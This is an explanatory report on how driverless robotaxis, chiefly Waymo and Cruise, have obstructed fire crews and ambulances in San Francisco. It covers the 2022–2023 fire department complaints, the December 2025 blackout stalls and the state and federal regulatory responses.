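# Robotaxis and Emergency Responders: How Driverless Cars Obstruct Ambulances and Fire Crews, and the Federal Rules Proposed in Response

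## What a robotaxi does when it meets an emergency, and who regulates it

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with no human driver on board. Passengers hail one through a phone app. The largest American operator by far is Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars handle ordinary streets well, but since 2022, fire, police and ambulance crews have reported driverless cars that stopped in front of their vehicles, drove into scenes where they were working, or kept moving when an officer raised a hand to stop them. These incidents depend on how the cars drive and what they do when their software can't find a good way to proceed. What anyone can do about them depends largely on which government has the power to act.

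### Driving without a driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a person is driving. The car may steer and keep its distance by itself, but the person has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions and the person may look away, but must take over when prompted. Robotaxis are Level 4, which doesn't need a person ready to take over. The system does all the driving within a defined set of streets, speeds and weather, called its operational design domain, and has to bring the car to safety by itself if something goes wrong. A Level 5 system would do the same anywhere a human could drive, but nobody has built one. The hardware and software that do the driving at Levels 3 to 5 are called an automated driving system, or ADS.

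An ADS repeats the same loop many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect the surroundings, microphones pick up sirens, and software identifies objects such as a cyclist, a traffic cone or a fire engine. The system then predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds and plans a path and speed that keep clear of those positions, obey the traffic rules and take the passenger toward the destination. The steering and brakes carry out the plan.

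A failure can occur at any of these steps, and a bystander can't tell which one failed. Waymo's filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, are more informative. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its car might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. The car had sensed the water but planned the wrong response. Two months later, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The first cause is a planning error and the second is a sensing error, so they need different repairs.

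Emergencies can make it unusually hard for a robotaxi to predict what other people on the road will do. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes the "traffic break", in which a California Highway Patrol car joins a freeway with its lights on and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. No sign or cone marks the closure, but a human driver who has never seen one tends to work out that the officer wants everyone to stay behind. A Waymo that met one in November 2026 tried to drive past. Hogan argues that driving is partly a social activity that involves nods, waves and improvisation, and that software built around the written rules of the road has the most trouble where people have temporarily set those rules aside. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because Waymo's cars have also missed conventional closures in construction zones.

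Planning also involves conflicting aims. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights would start moving again before the lights went out. The defect description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) also mentions features that Waymo had designed to avoid impeding priority vehicles. A rule that makes a car clear the way can move it when it should stay stopped, and a rule that keeps it stopped can just as easily leave it blocking the way.

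### Why an uncertain car stops

When the software cannot find a plan that it rates as safe enough, it slows down, and if the uncertainty persists, it stops. Engineers call the end state the minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop, that an automated driving system (ADS) brings the car to when it cannot or should not continue. The car may end up in a parking space, on a hard shoulder or, failing those, in its current lane. This is a sensible default. A stationary car adds no speed to a collision, drivers behind can usually see it and steer around it, and a few minutes' delay is a minor inconvenience for a passenger.

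SAE defines the minimal risk condition in terms of crash risk and does not count the time an ambulance loses behind a stopped car. A robotaxi can therefore reach that condition exactly as designed and still block an emergency vehicle. On a residential road with parked cars on both sides and a single usable lane, a human driver who sees a fire engine in the mirror will drive a few metres ahead to a driveway, mount the kerb, or edge through a red light. A robotaxi that has stopped in the lane to wait for help does none of this, and the engine cannot get past. At the scene, crews need room for hoses, for the stabilizing legs of a ladder truck and for the ambulance to leave, so a car stopped at what would normally be a considerate distance may still be in the way.

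Robotaxis running the same software are likely to all respond to a confusing situation in the same way, whereas human drivers would do various things, some of them useful. In April 2026 a system malfunction left more than 100 robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu frozen in traffic in Wuhan, according to The Next Web (2026). No emergency caused the malfunction, but any ambulance in those streets would have had to find its way around the stopped cars.

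### What the law asks of a human driver

States set traffic law in the United States, and they largely agree on how drivers must respond to emergency vehicles. When one approaches with siren and lights, California and Texas both require drivers to yield, pull over to the right-hand edge of the road clear of any intersection, and stay stopped until it has passed. Stopping alone is not enough, because drivers must also leave a clear path. When the emergency vehicle is parked with its lights on, "move over" laws require drivers to change lanes or slow down as they pass. California also forbids driving over a fire hose.

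An officer's directions override traffic signals, so a driver should go through a red light when waved on and wait at a green when told to. Refusing such a lawful order is an offence, and so is obstructing an emergency crew. These rules assume a human driver who can understand gestures and be punished by a court. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reports that Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, said in July 2026 that people who impede emergency operations face fines and even jail. Axios noted that it was unclear how NHTSA would punish a company whose car does the same.

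### Help from a distance

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistance staff, who work in an office and help the car when its software can't resolve a situation. Typically, the car stops or slows before something ambiguous and sends camera images with a query, such as whether a lane is closed. The staff member answers or marks a route for the car to consider. The automated driving system (ADS) then does the driving, and its own collision checks continue to apply.

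Remote driving is a different job, in which a person steers, accelerates and brakes over the network, so any lag in the connection delays the car's response. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels about 18 feet during a half-second delay. Most companies avoid remote driving for that reason. Markey (2026), a letter to NHTSA from the Massachusetts senator Ed Markey, describes an inquiry into seven companies, which found that remote staff "generally do not teleoperate the vehicle" and supply guidance or approvals instead. Markey accepts that such staff may be a useful safeguard, but he objects that standards for their location, their qualifications and the permissible lag vary widely, and that all the companies refused to disclose how often staff step in.

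Waymo must file quarterly figures with California's utility regulator, which give a partial picture of how often its cars need remote help. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1,760 a day. That is about four for every hundred rides, or one every 200 miles, and the rate per mile was unchanged from the previous quarter. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes."

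Remote staff see only what the car's sensors send them, and they usually cannot make the car take a path that its software rejects. They can also attend to only so many cars at once, which became clear during the San Francisco power failure of December 2025.

### What a responder can do to the car

A firefighter with a robotaxi in the way has no driver to shout at. The alternatives, roughly in order of effort, are these:

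- Signal to it, with a siren, flares, cones or a raised hand. This is the fastest method and the only one that needs nobody's help, but it works only if the software detects the signal and reads it correctly.
- Phone the company. The large operators give police and fire departments a number that staff answer at any hour, and those staff can send the car an instruction. The responder has to know the number, get through, and explain which car is where.
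- Speak through the car. Robotaxis carry microphones and speakers, so an officer standing beside one can talk to the company's staff without dialling, provided someone at the other end has noticed and opened the line.
- Take the wheel. A police officer can get into the driver's seat of a Waymo and drive it off, normally after staff have released the controls. This uses up an officer. It also depends on there being a wheel: the purpose-built pod of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has no steering wheel or pedals.
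- Tow it or push it. This falls mostly to second responders, the tow and road crews who clear a scene afterwards, and it is slow. Electric cars generally need a flatbed truck, because dragging one with its driven wheels on the ground can damage the motors.

Before a robotaxi arrives, officials can also send the company a geofence notice, a request to keep its fleet out of a marked area for a time. Its usefulness depends on how soon officials send it and how quickly the company applies it.

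Responders learn the procedures for a particular model from an emergency response guide and a shorter rescue sheet, standard documents that explain how to contact, move, disable and open a vehicle. With several companies and models on the road, that is a lot to remember. In a twenty-month project for the state's transport department, a team at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute produced a common response guide and a second guide for recognizing a driverless vehicle (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025, *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*). Some operators started up in Texas and others closed during the project, and the team warned readers to check anything they planned to cite from its work.

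### How many there are

The best count of Waymo's fleet, from its latest federal recalls, is 4,488 vehicles, apparently every driverless car the company runs (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In June the forecasting site FutureSearch put the number at 3,871. The number of places where Waymo operates depends on how they are counted. In mid-November the company gave 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Two weeks earlier, its map showed 15 cities, with 15 more listed as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

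The cars are spread unevenly across cities. In September, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cited Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix, over 300 in Austin and about 100 in Dallas. A fire crew in San Francisco therefore meets these cars much more often than one in Dallas.

In March 2026, Waymo said it provided more than half a million rides a week, up from 400,000 in February. It has not updated that figure since, so the true number is probably higher. California alone accounted for about 357,000 rides a week in September. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Waymo had fewer than 4,500 cars in late November, so the first target looks out of reach. Reaching the second would still multiply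 encounters with fire engines several times over, unless the cars improve.

Waymo's competitors remain small by comparison. In the spring of 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, Zoox was carrying passengers in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and Tesla's service operated only in Austin, where just a few of its cars ran without a human safety monitor. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company and once Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, has closed.

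### Who is in charge

The federal government regulates the vehicle through NHTSA, which writes safety standards for things like brakes, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify for themselves that they comply. NHTSA does not approve a car before it goes on the road, and no federal standard sets out how an ADS should behave at a fire. The agency can investigate a safety defect and press for a recall, which is a manufacturer's formal notice of the defect and its remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software that can be installed without a garage visit, sometimes before the public hears of the recall. Every affected Waymo already had the school-bus fix when the company filed its recall in December 2025.

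States regulate driving. They write the traffic code, register vehicles, set insurance rules and decide whether driverless cars may operate at all. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses companies to carry passengers and approves the areas they serve, most recently an expansion to 18 counties in August 2026. Other states require much less. Trefz and colleagues listed thirteen that had set standards for the plans in which companies explain to emergency responders how to deal with their cars.

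On November 11, 2026, the California DMV amended Waymo's permit to bar it from freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order applies only in California, and that Waymo itself chose to suspend driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. On November 20 the company announced the two federal recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for officers directing traffic by hand, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The state could take the cars off a class of road at once, while the federal process reached the whole national fleet but relied on a defect notice that the company itself wrote.

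Preemption, under which federal law displaces state or local law, determines the boundary between federal and state authority. Where a federal vehicle standard exists, a state may not impose a different one on the same aspect of performance. No federal standard covers driving behaviour, so states have been able to make their own rules, and several bills now in Congress would change how much freedom they have.

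Cities have very little power over robotaxis, although they employ the police officers and most of the firefighters who encounter them. Texas law forbids cities to regulate automated vehicles. In California the state issues the permits, and a city that objects can argue its case before the state agencies like any other interested party. It cannot cap the number of robotaxis on its streets or suspend a company after its cars cause problems. Airports are a partial exception. San Francisco owns its airport, and Waymo needed the airport's permission to pick up passengers there.

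## San Francisco, 2022 and 2023: the first fire department complaints

San Francisco firefighters began filing written reports about driverless cars in April 2022. At 4:06 a.m. on April 5, Engine 12 was heading east on 17th Street to a working fire with its lights and siren on. A garbage truck was stopped in its lane while the driver collected trash. The crew would normally have gone around it, but a driverless Cruise car came from the opposite direction and stopped beside the truck. The engine was stuck until the garbage truck's driver ran back and moved the truck. An officer described the delay on an "Unusual Occurrence" form, which crews use to tell the chief about anything irregular, and a senior colleague added that the cars were "becoming a nuisance".

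### How the department collected its reports

Reporters later obtained these forms through public-records requests. One release, the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2023), contains 76 forms dated from April 2022 to August 21, 2023. They describe 68 incidents, some of which appear twice because two crews wrote about them or an officer had to refile on a newer form. Only three of the incidents are from 2022. About two thirds of the incidents involve Cruise, and nearly all the rest involve Waymo.

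Growing fleets explain part of the rise, but the department was also reporting more diligently. On April 26, 2023, a deputy chief noted on one form that many more incidents were probably going unreported. He told battalion chiefs to make sure their crews reported them, so that the department could give the companies and the authorities a more accurate picture. In June the department introduced an "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" form, with boxes for the company, the licence plate and the time the company took to respond. Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site that published 55 of the reports that August, found that crews had written the vast majority of them since May. The increase from winter to summer therefore doesn't reliably show whether the cars were getting worse. The senior officers were not neutral either. A week before the deputy chief's instruction, one of them had suggested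 a formal letter asking the state to end the scheme.

The city also kept a wider tally that covered blocked traffic and public transport as well as emergencies. In *Safety Issues Regarding Driverless AV Interactions with First Responders*, fire chief Jeanine Nicholson, her deputy for operations Darius Luttropp and colleagues (2023) reported almost 600 incidents since driverless service began, and said this was probably a fraction of the true number. They used 911 calls, city staff and social media as sources because the companies did not disclose their own figures.

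### What the cars did

Waymo robotaxis blocked Engine 2's fire station twice in June 2023, both times during a medical call. On the morning of June 5, a car was standing across the engine's bay when the crew was called to a patient who was short of breath. The passenger got out and walked away. A firefighter climbed in and spoke to a Waymo employee, who was "flustered", and the car took more than two minutes to move. On June 7, more than eight minutes passed before anyone could switch another Waymo to manual mode, and Engine 2 could not answer the call.

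Driverless cars also blocked crews on narrow streets. On June 15 a rescue squad on its way to a medical call met a Waymo on Julian Avenue and had to back out. The crew estimated that this took about four minutes, though few crews estimated their delays. Nine days later a Waymo facing Engine 1 blocked its way on Falmouth Street, and Waymo's support staff could not reverse the car remotely. While the crew were dealing with the car, a call came in for an unconscious patient with abnormal breathing, and the engine had to back up and take another route.

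Driverless cars also drove over fire hoses. In June 2022 one stopped in front of water-filled supply lines on Anza Street, then accelerated over them at 10 to 15 miles an hour. Tumlin, Chang and Hillis (2023) explain in *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145*, a legal filing by the city's transport and planning agencies, that an empty hose can wind around a wheel and sweep firefighters off their feet, while a full one can burst and cut off the water. In May 2023 a Cruise car ran over hoses outside Station 2 during a drill and damaged couplings worth several thousand dollars.

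Barriers did not always keep the cars out. During a windstorm on March 21, 2023, fallen trees brought down overhead trolleybus wires, and the crew of Engine 41 closed a block of Clay Street with caution tape and sandwich boards. Two Cruise cars drove through the tape, snagged a low-hanging wire on their roof sensors and dragged it uphill through a second line of tape until the tension stopped them. Transit workers had already cut the power. The officer noted that neither car seemed to have detected the wire, the tape or the drag on its roof.

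The obstruction that came closest to threatening lives happened before dawn on July 14, 2023. Truck 5 arrived at an occupied apartment building on Post Street, where fire was blowing out of a top-floor window. A Cruise car was stopped in the middle of the road with its hazard lights on, blocking both places where the crew could have raised the aerial ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then drove to the far side of the street. Once the truck was out of its way, the Cruise car drove off. The officer immediately reported the lost ladder position to the incident commander, but recorded no resulting injury.

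Taken together, the reports suggest that several cars stopped because of emergency lights and stayed put for as long as the lights were on. A Waymo halted on Interstate 280 when a fire engine came up behind it, and the crew turned off their lights to get it going again. In August 2023, Truck 12 could not leave its station for an emergency until the crew switched off every light, after which the Cruise car outside moved away. A police officer protecting a crash scene, where a colleague lay injured, turned off his warning lights and moved his patrol car so that a Cruise could turn into a side street. The law requires vehicles to clear the path before stopping, which these cars had not done.

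Many of the other reports describe less serious incidents. In some, the crew did not have its emergency lights on, and in others the alarm was false. Officers often described the harm the cars would have caused in a real fire. On August 14, for example, a Cruise car stopped within ten feet of a ladder truck, too close for the crew to have pulled out the ladders if they had needed them.

The file also lacks a report on the Waymo that crept toward a fire hose in the Sunset District on February 9, 2023, an incident known from police footage. An officer shouted at the car and lit a flare, and colleagues eventually got it into park. Another missing report concerns the Cruise car that stopped near the scene of a shooting in the Mission District on June 9, 2023, which wounded nine people. A bystander's video of the car spread widely, and Cruise said that emergency vehicles had been able to get past.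 Without a crew report or a published log from the car, there is little evidence for checking the video or the company's account.

### The hearing and the vote

On August 7, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) held a hearing on the complaints, three days before a scheduled vote on expanding both companies' paid service. Nicholson told the commission that her crews had written 55 reports. "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles," she said, in a recording that Kerr (2023) broadcast.

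Much of the argument was about how long it took to reach someone who could move a car. Cruise testified that it had sent staff to retrieve vehicles 177 times, taking 14 minutes on average. Tumlin and colleagues objected that these figures left out every case in which staff had freed the car remotely. Luttropp explained that the companies' procedures assumed crews had a telephone, which firefighters do not usually carry. Crews could instead speak to remote staff by leaning through the car's window, but they had to wait for someone to lower it. Waymo replied that it had trained more than 900 of the city's police and firefighters. The fire department thought the training did not address its crews' problems and wanted the companies to change the cars instead. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* lists the department's three requests: a way for crews to take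 manual control, a way to speak to remote staff without leaning into the car, and automatic notice to the companies of places to avoid.

The commission approved the expansion on August 10 by three votes to one. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) let Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars, and its *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) gave Waymo the same permission. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), both companies could already carry passengers in driverless cars around the clock if the rides were free, but fares gave them a reason to put many more cars on the road. In July, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had told investors that he meant to multiply the company's fleet of 390 cars several times over within six months.

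The commission called improper interactions with fire crews "hazardous for first responders" and for anyone near the emergency. But it held that the DMV was responsible for judging whether a car could drive safely, and that the commission's own rules required only a complete and reasonable plan for protecting passengers, which Cruise had supplied. It dismissed the city's cases as "anecdotes" that did not amount to "a sufficiently robust set of facts".

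The criticism had some merit, since the city had no count of how often the cars met emergency crews without trouble. But the commission had never required the companies to collect that data. Tumlin and colleagues noted that companies did not have to report interference with responders, or even keep track of it. Genevieve Shiroma, the dissenting commissioner, wanted a better explanation of why the incidents happened before she would vote. She asked for a delay until November, according to Mission Local (2023). Mission Local also reported that John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been Cruise's lawyer from 2019 to 2021 and had not recused himself. Reynolds conceded in a CPUC press release that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers.

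### The death on Harrison Street

On the night of August 14, 2023, four days after the vote, a city bus struck a pedestrian, Sammy Davis, at Seventh and Harrison streets. Davis died at the hospital 20 to 30 minutes after arriving by ambulance. The paramedics blamed Cruise in two reports, which can be compared with the company's video.

Harrison Street has four lanes, all running west. The paramedics wrote that their patient lay in the left two lanes, behind a fire engine and a police car, and that two stationary Cruise cars blocked the right two. Police officers tried but failed to take manual control of the cars. The crew had to find an officer to move the police car before the ambulance could leave. They concluded in one of the two reports that "this delay, no matter how minimal, contributed to a poor [patient] outcome." Neither report gave the length of the delay. A note on the first report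 shows that, after the crew had reached that conclusion, a supervisor was still trying to find out how long the cars had stood there.

Cruise told The New York Times that the ambulance left as soon as Davis was aboard and "was never impeded", according to *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023). In footage that Cruise gave the newspaper, one Cruise car appeared to leave before the paramedics loaded Davis. A second stayed, and other traffic, including another ambulance, passed to its right. Davis's ambulance got past the second car about 90 seconds after Davis was loaded.

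Understanding AI's reporter also watched the video and concluded that the paramedics were wrong about two blocked lanes, because the two Cruise cars had been standing one behind the other in a single lane. But the rear car had not moved for more than six minutes, and it stayed there for about a minute after Davis was in the ambulance. A fire engine then reversed to let the ambulance out on the left. Cruise argued that the ambulance could have used the open lane on the right, as other vehicles had, though the reporter was unsure that it was wide enough. Two emergency physicians told him that leaving a minute earlier would probably not have saved someone so badly hurt.

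SFist (2023) reported that in September the fire department and the city's transport agency confirmed that a bus had hit Davis, and said press reports that the chief blamed Cruise for the death were "inaccurate". They did not say that the cars had behaved properly. A Cruise car probably made it harder for the ambulance to leave, but probably did not affect whether Davis survived. The paramedics were well placed to see that their way out was obstructed, but not to judge how much the obstruction mattered.

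### The fire-engine collision and the end of Cruise

Three days later, shortly after 10 p.m. on August 17, a fire engine on its way to an emergency hit a Cruise car at a junction in the Tenderloin. The car's only passenger went to hospital with injuries that the company believed were not severe. Cruise said in a public post, reproduced by Fortune (2023), that its car had entered the junction on a green light. The city said the car had failed to yield to a vehicle with its lights and siren on. Both accounts can be true, because drivers must yield to a fire engine responding to an emergency even when they have a green light.

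The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night while it investigated. The company agreed, in effect taking half its robotaxis off the city's streets (Hetzner, 2023, *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets*). The week before, ten Cruise cars had stalled together in North Beach, and another had driven into wet concrete. The city asked the CPUC to reconsider its vote. That request was still pending on October 24, when the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*).

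Cruise lost its permits after a crash on October 2, 2023, not because of the fire crews' complaints. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, which was involved in roughly a third of the fire department's incidents, kept its permits and continued to expand.

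By October 2023 the city's emergency managers had begun sending the companies electronic notices of active fires and the distance to keep from them, an early form of geofence notice. SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023), a review for the county transport authority's board, reported that it was too soon to tell whether the notices worked. It also found that state and federal safety data still included none of the street incidents it described. Kevin Mullin, a Bay Area congressman who later sponsored the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, had joined Nancy Pelosi in writing to NHTSA about the cars.

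Crew reports were the only public record of a kind of failure that crash statistics miss. They usually described what the cars did specifically enough to act on, but they could not establish how often these failures happened. Understanding AI compared about 60 incidents with more than four million miles of driving in 2023 and got fewer than one per 60,000 miles, but nobody had a comparable figure for human drivers, who also get in the way of ambulances. Firefighters could not time a delay while connecting a hose, either. The cars' own logs held the times and positions that would have settled most of the arguments, including the one on Harrison Street, but Cruise chose which footage to show and to whom.

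## The San Francisco power failure of December 2025

In 2022 and 2023, crews usually dealt with one or two driverless cars at a time. On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo robotaxis stopped in the road across the affected districts. Fortune (2025) described videos in which some cars halted at dark intersections with hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and drivers swerved around them.

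### From noon to midnight

Pacific Gas and Electric, the city's power company, said the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected, according to Smart Cities Dive. Some traffic signals had apparently failed earlier, since Waymo (2026), a filing to the CPUC, reports the first dark signals at about noon.

The fire department sent a crew to the burning substation at 2:18 p.m. The crew arrived two minutes later and found a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move the car to make room for incoming units instead of doing their assigned jobs. This account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency management departments.

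Waymo began calling cars back to its depots at about 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power. Around the same time, 911 dispatchers started phoning the company's hotline for first responders. Waymo maintains that its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours, and that requests to its remote assistance staff did not far exceed the usual volume until about 5 p.m. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, told a hearing that problems with the cars began "almost immediately". The car at the substation supports Carroll's account. Waymo could still be right about the volume of requests, since one blocked street would barely change it.

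The two most serious delays to crews began within 20 minutes of each other. At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near Natoma and Seventh streets, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff phoned the hotline at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when a Waymo field team would arrive. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city did not report the patient's condition or outcome, so the medical effect of the delay is unknown.

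At 5:32 p.m. firefighters were on their way to a fire near Grant Avenue in Chinatown. The city immediately sent the robotaxi companies a geofence notice, and sent another at 5:37. The first unit got through in four minutes, but a Waymo stopped across Grant Avenue at Sacramento Street blocked a later one. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. The notices may have kept other robotaxis out of the area, but they could not clear one that was already stuck there.

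Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. A few days later, it wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that after the suspension it had told its cars to pull over and park, and had brought them back in waves, to avoid adding to the congestion or obstructing emergency vehicles. The city's records suggest a slower recovery, with reports of stopped cars most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m.

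The blackout had already strained emergency services. Dispatchers took 3,978 calls to 911 that day, compared with an average of 2,785. The fire department's calls rose by 58 percent, partly because people were trapped in elevators and building alarms had gone off. Most of this was unrelated to robotaxis, but between 3 and 8 p.m. dispatchers also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of which was hold time according to the city's filing, though press reports often say all of it was. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo directly.

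The hotline had also failed on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

### How many cars stopped

Waymo at first withheld its figures as confidential. On January 9, 2026, its representative Jack Stoddard told the CPUC only that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. and had logged 1,593 "stoppage events", which the CPUC defines as stops of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

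Many later accounts have reported the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA (2026), the county transport authority's summary of the March hearing, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, as does KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Only 829 cars were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once. Waymo has not disclosed how many different cars stopped.

More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve the rest. The city used Waymo's percentage to estimate that there were up to 64 retrievals, and the transport authority counted at least 63. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's own crews or tow trucks collected 62 cars and first responders moved two, which also adds up to 64. City records show first responders moving at least four, and the city thinks that is an undercount. Some of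 the cars that Waymo collected had parked out of the way of traffic, so not every retrieved car was blocking a street.

The total of 1,593 stops could overstate or understate the disruption. Waymo points out that it includes ordinary stops, such as a car waiting behind a stationary vehicle, and stops unrelated to dark signals. But a two-minute stop and a two-hour stop each count once. Even if every stop had lasted only the two-minute minimum, the cars would have stood still for a combined 53 hours. The durations and locations would show how many stops mattered to emergency crews, but Waymo has kept them confidential.

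The city separately counted 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, using calls from the public and reports from fire officers and transit operators. A fifth of the 42 mentioned emergency services, and a quarter involved more than one car. In seven incidents a Waymo blocked a vehicle of Muni, the city's public transport system, in one case for 41 minutes. The true figure was probably higher, because the count left out complaints without a location and city staff had more urgent work than writing reports. The city acknowledged that it could not cleanly separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout.

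### Why so many stopped at once

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that Saturday they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. In some cases, though, a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited where it was for the answer. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when it had few cars, and wrote that it had worked in smaller outages.

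Waymo's remote staff work as a shared pool, according to a company letter that the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published with six other companies' replies. A worker answers one car's request, usually in seconds, and then returns to the pool to help any car that asks next. The software resolves most requests before anyone replies. In *Advice, not control* (2026), posted in February, Waymo reported about 70 workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. One worker can support about 43 cars because the cars usually need help at different times, but in a blackout hundreds of cars meet the same problem within a few hours.

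Waiting times can grow quickly. Suppose that 20 workers are on duty and each request takes one of them two minutes (these numbers are illustrative, not Waymo's). Together they can answer ten requests a minute. The line stays short until requests arrive faster than that, and then it grows for as long as the surge lasts.

| Requests per minute | Share of workers' time in use | Wait for a car that asks after one hour |
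|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | Almost none |
| 9 | 90% | About half a minute on average |
| 12 | 100% | About 12 minutes |
| 15 | 100% | About 30 minutes |

At 15 requests a minute, the workers answer ten and the line grows by five. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the line then waits 30 minutes. In general, if *r* requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer *c*, with *r* greater than *c*, a car that asks after *t* minutes waits about (*r* − *c*) × *t* ÷ *c* minutes. Increasing requests by a third, from 9 a minute to 12, makes the wait after an hour more than 20 times as long.

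The same arithmetic applies if all the requests arrive at once. If 200 cars request help, the first 20 get it immediately, the next 20 wait two minutes, and the last 20 wait 18 minutes. The average wait is nine minutes. With 400 cars, the average is 19 minutes and the last 20 wait 38.

A long line also takes time to clear. If 300 cars are waiting and requests fall back to four a minute, the line shrinks by only six cars a minute and takes 50 minutes to empty. This may partly explain why reports of stopped cars peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Another likely reason is that cars heading for the depot still had to cross dark intersections.

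If all 70 Waymo workers had been free to answer and each answer had taken ten seconds, they could have handled 420 requests a minute. To keep them busy, each of the 829 cars would have had to send a request about every two minutes. So it is likely that only some of the workers could take these requests, or that each request took far longer than usual. Waymo wrote in its letter that it certifies each worker for particular kinds of request, which gives some support to the first possibility. Waymo has not published the waiting times or staffing for that evening.

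Gridlock probably made each case slower to resolve. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars before others could move. Confirming that an intersection is clear does not help a car stuck behind another stalled Waymo. The commentary argued that this problem is hard to solve if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a fleet.

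### The March hearing

A committee of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo on March 2, 2026. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response program, said that Waymo "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had delayed both its remote assistance and its answers to the first-responder hotline. That suggests the two services shared staff, or at least that heavy demand on one slowed the other.

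Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had called the hearing, asked how the company could justify relying on operators in the Philippines during an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, replied that their location "had no implications" for what happened. The queue explanation is consistent with his answer, since a queue forms when there are too few operators, wherever they are. Mahmood had a stronger argument about the hotline, contrasting the 53-minute call with a state law, due to take effect that July, that would require companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

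Cooper said that since December Waymo had updated its whole fleet to handle dark signals better and improved its staffing during major incidents. SFCTA recorded more training for hotline staff and a triage system for urgent problems. In its January filing, Waymo had also described an internal alarm that goes off when requests about dead signals jump and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often.

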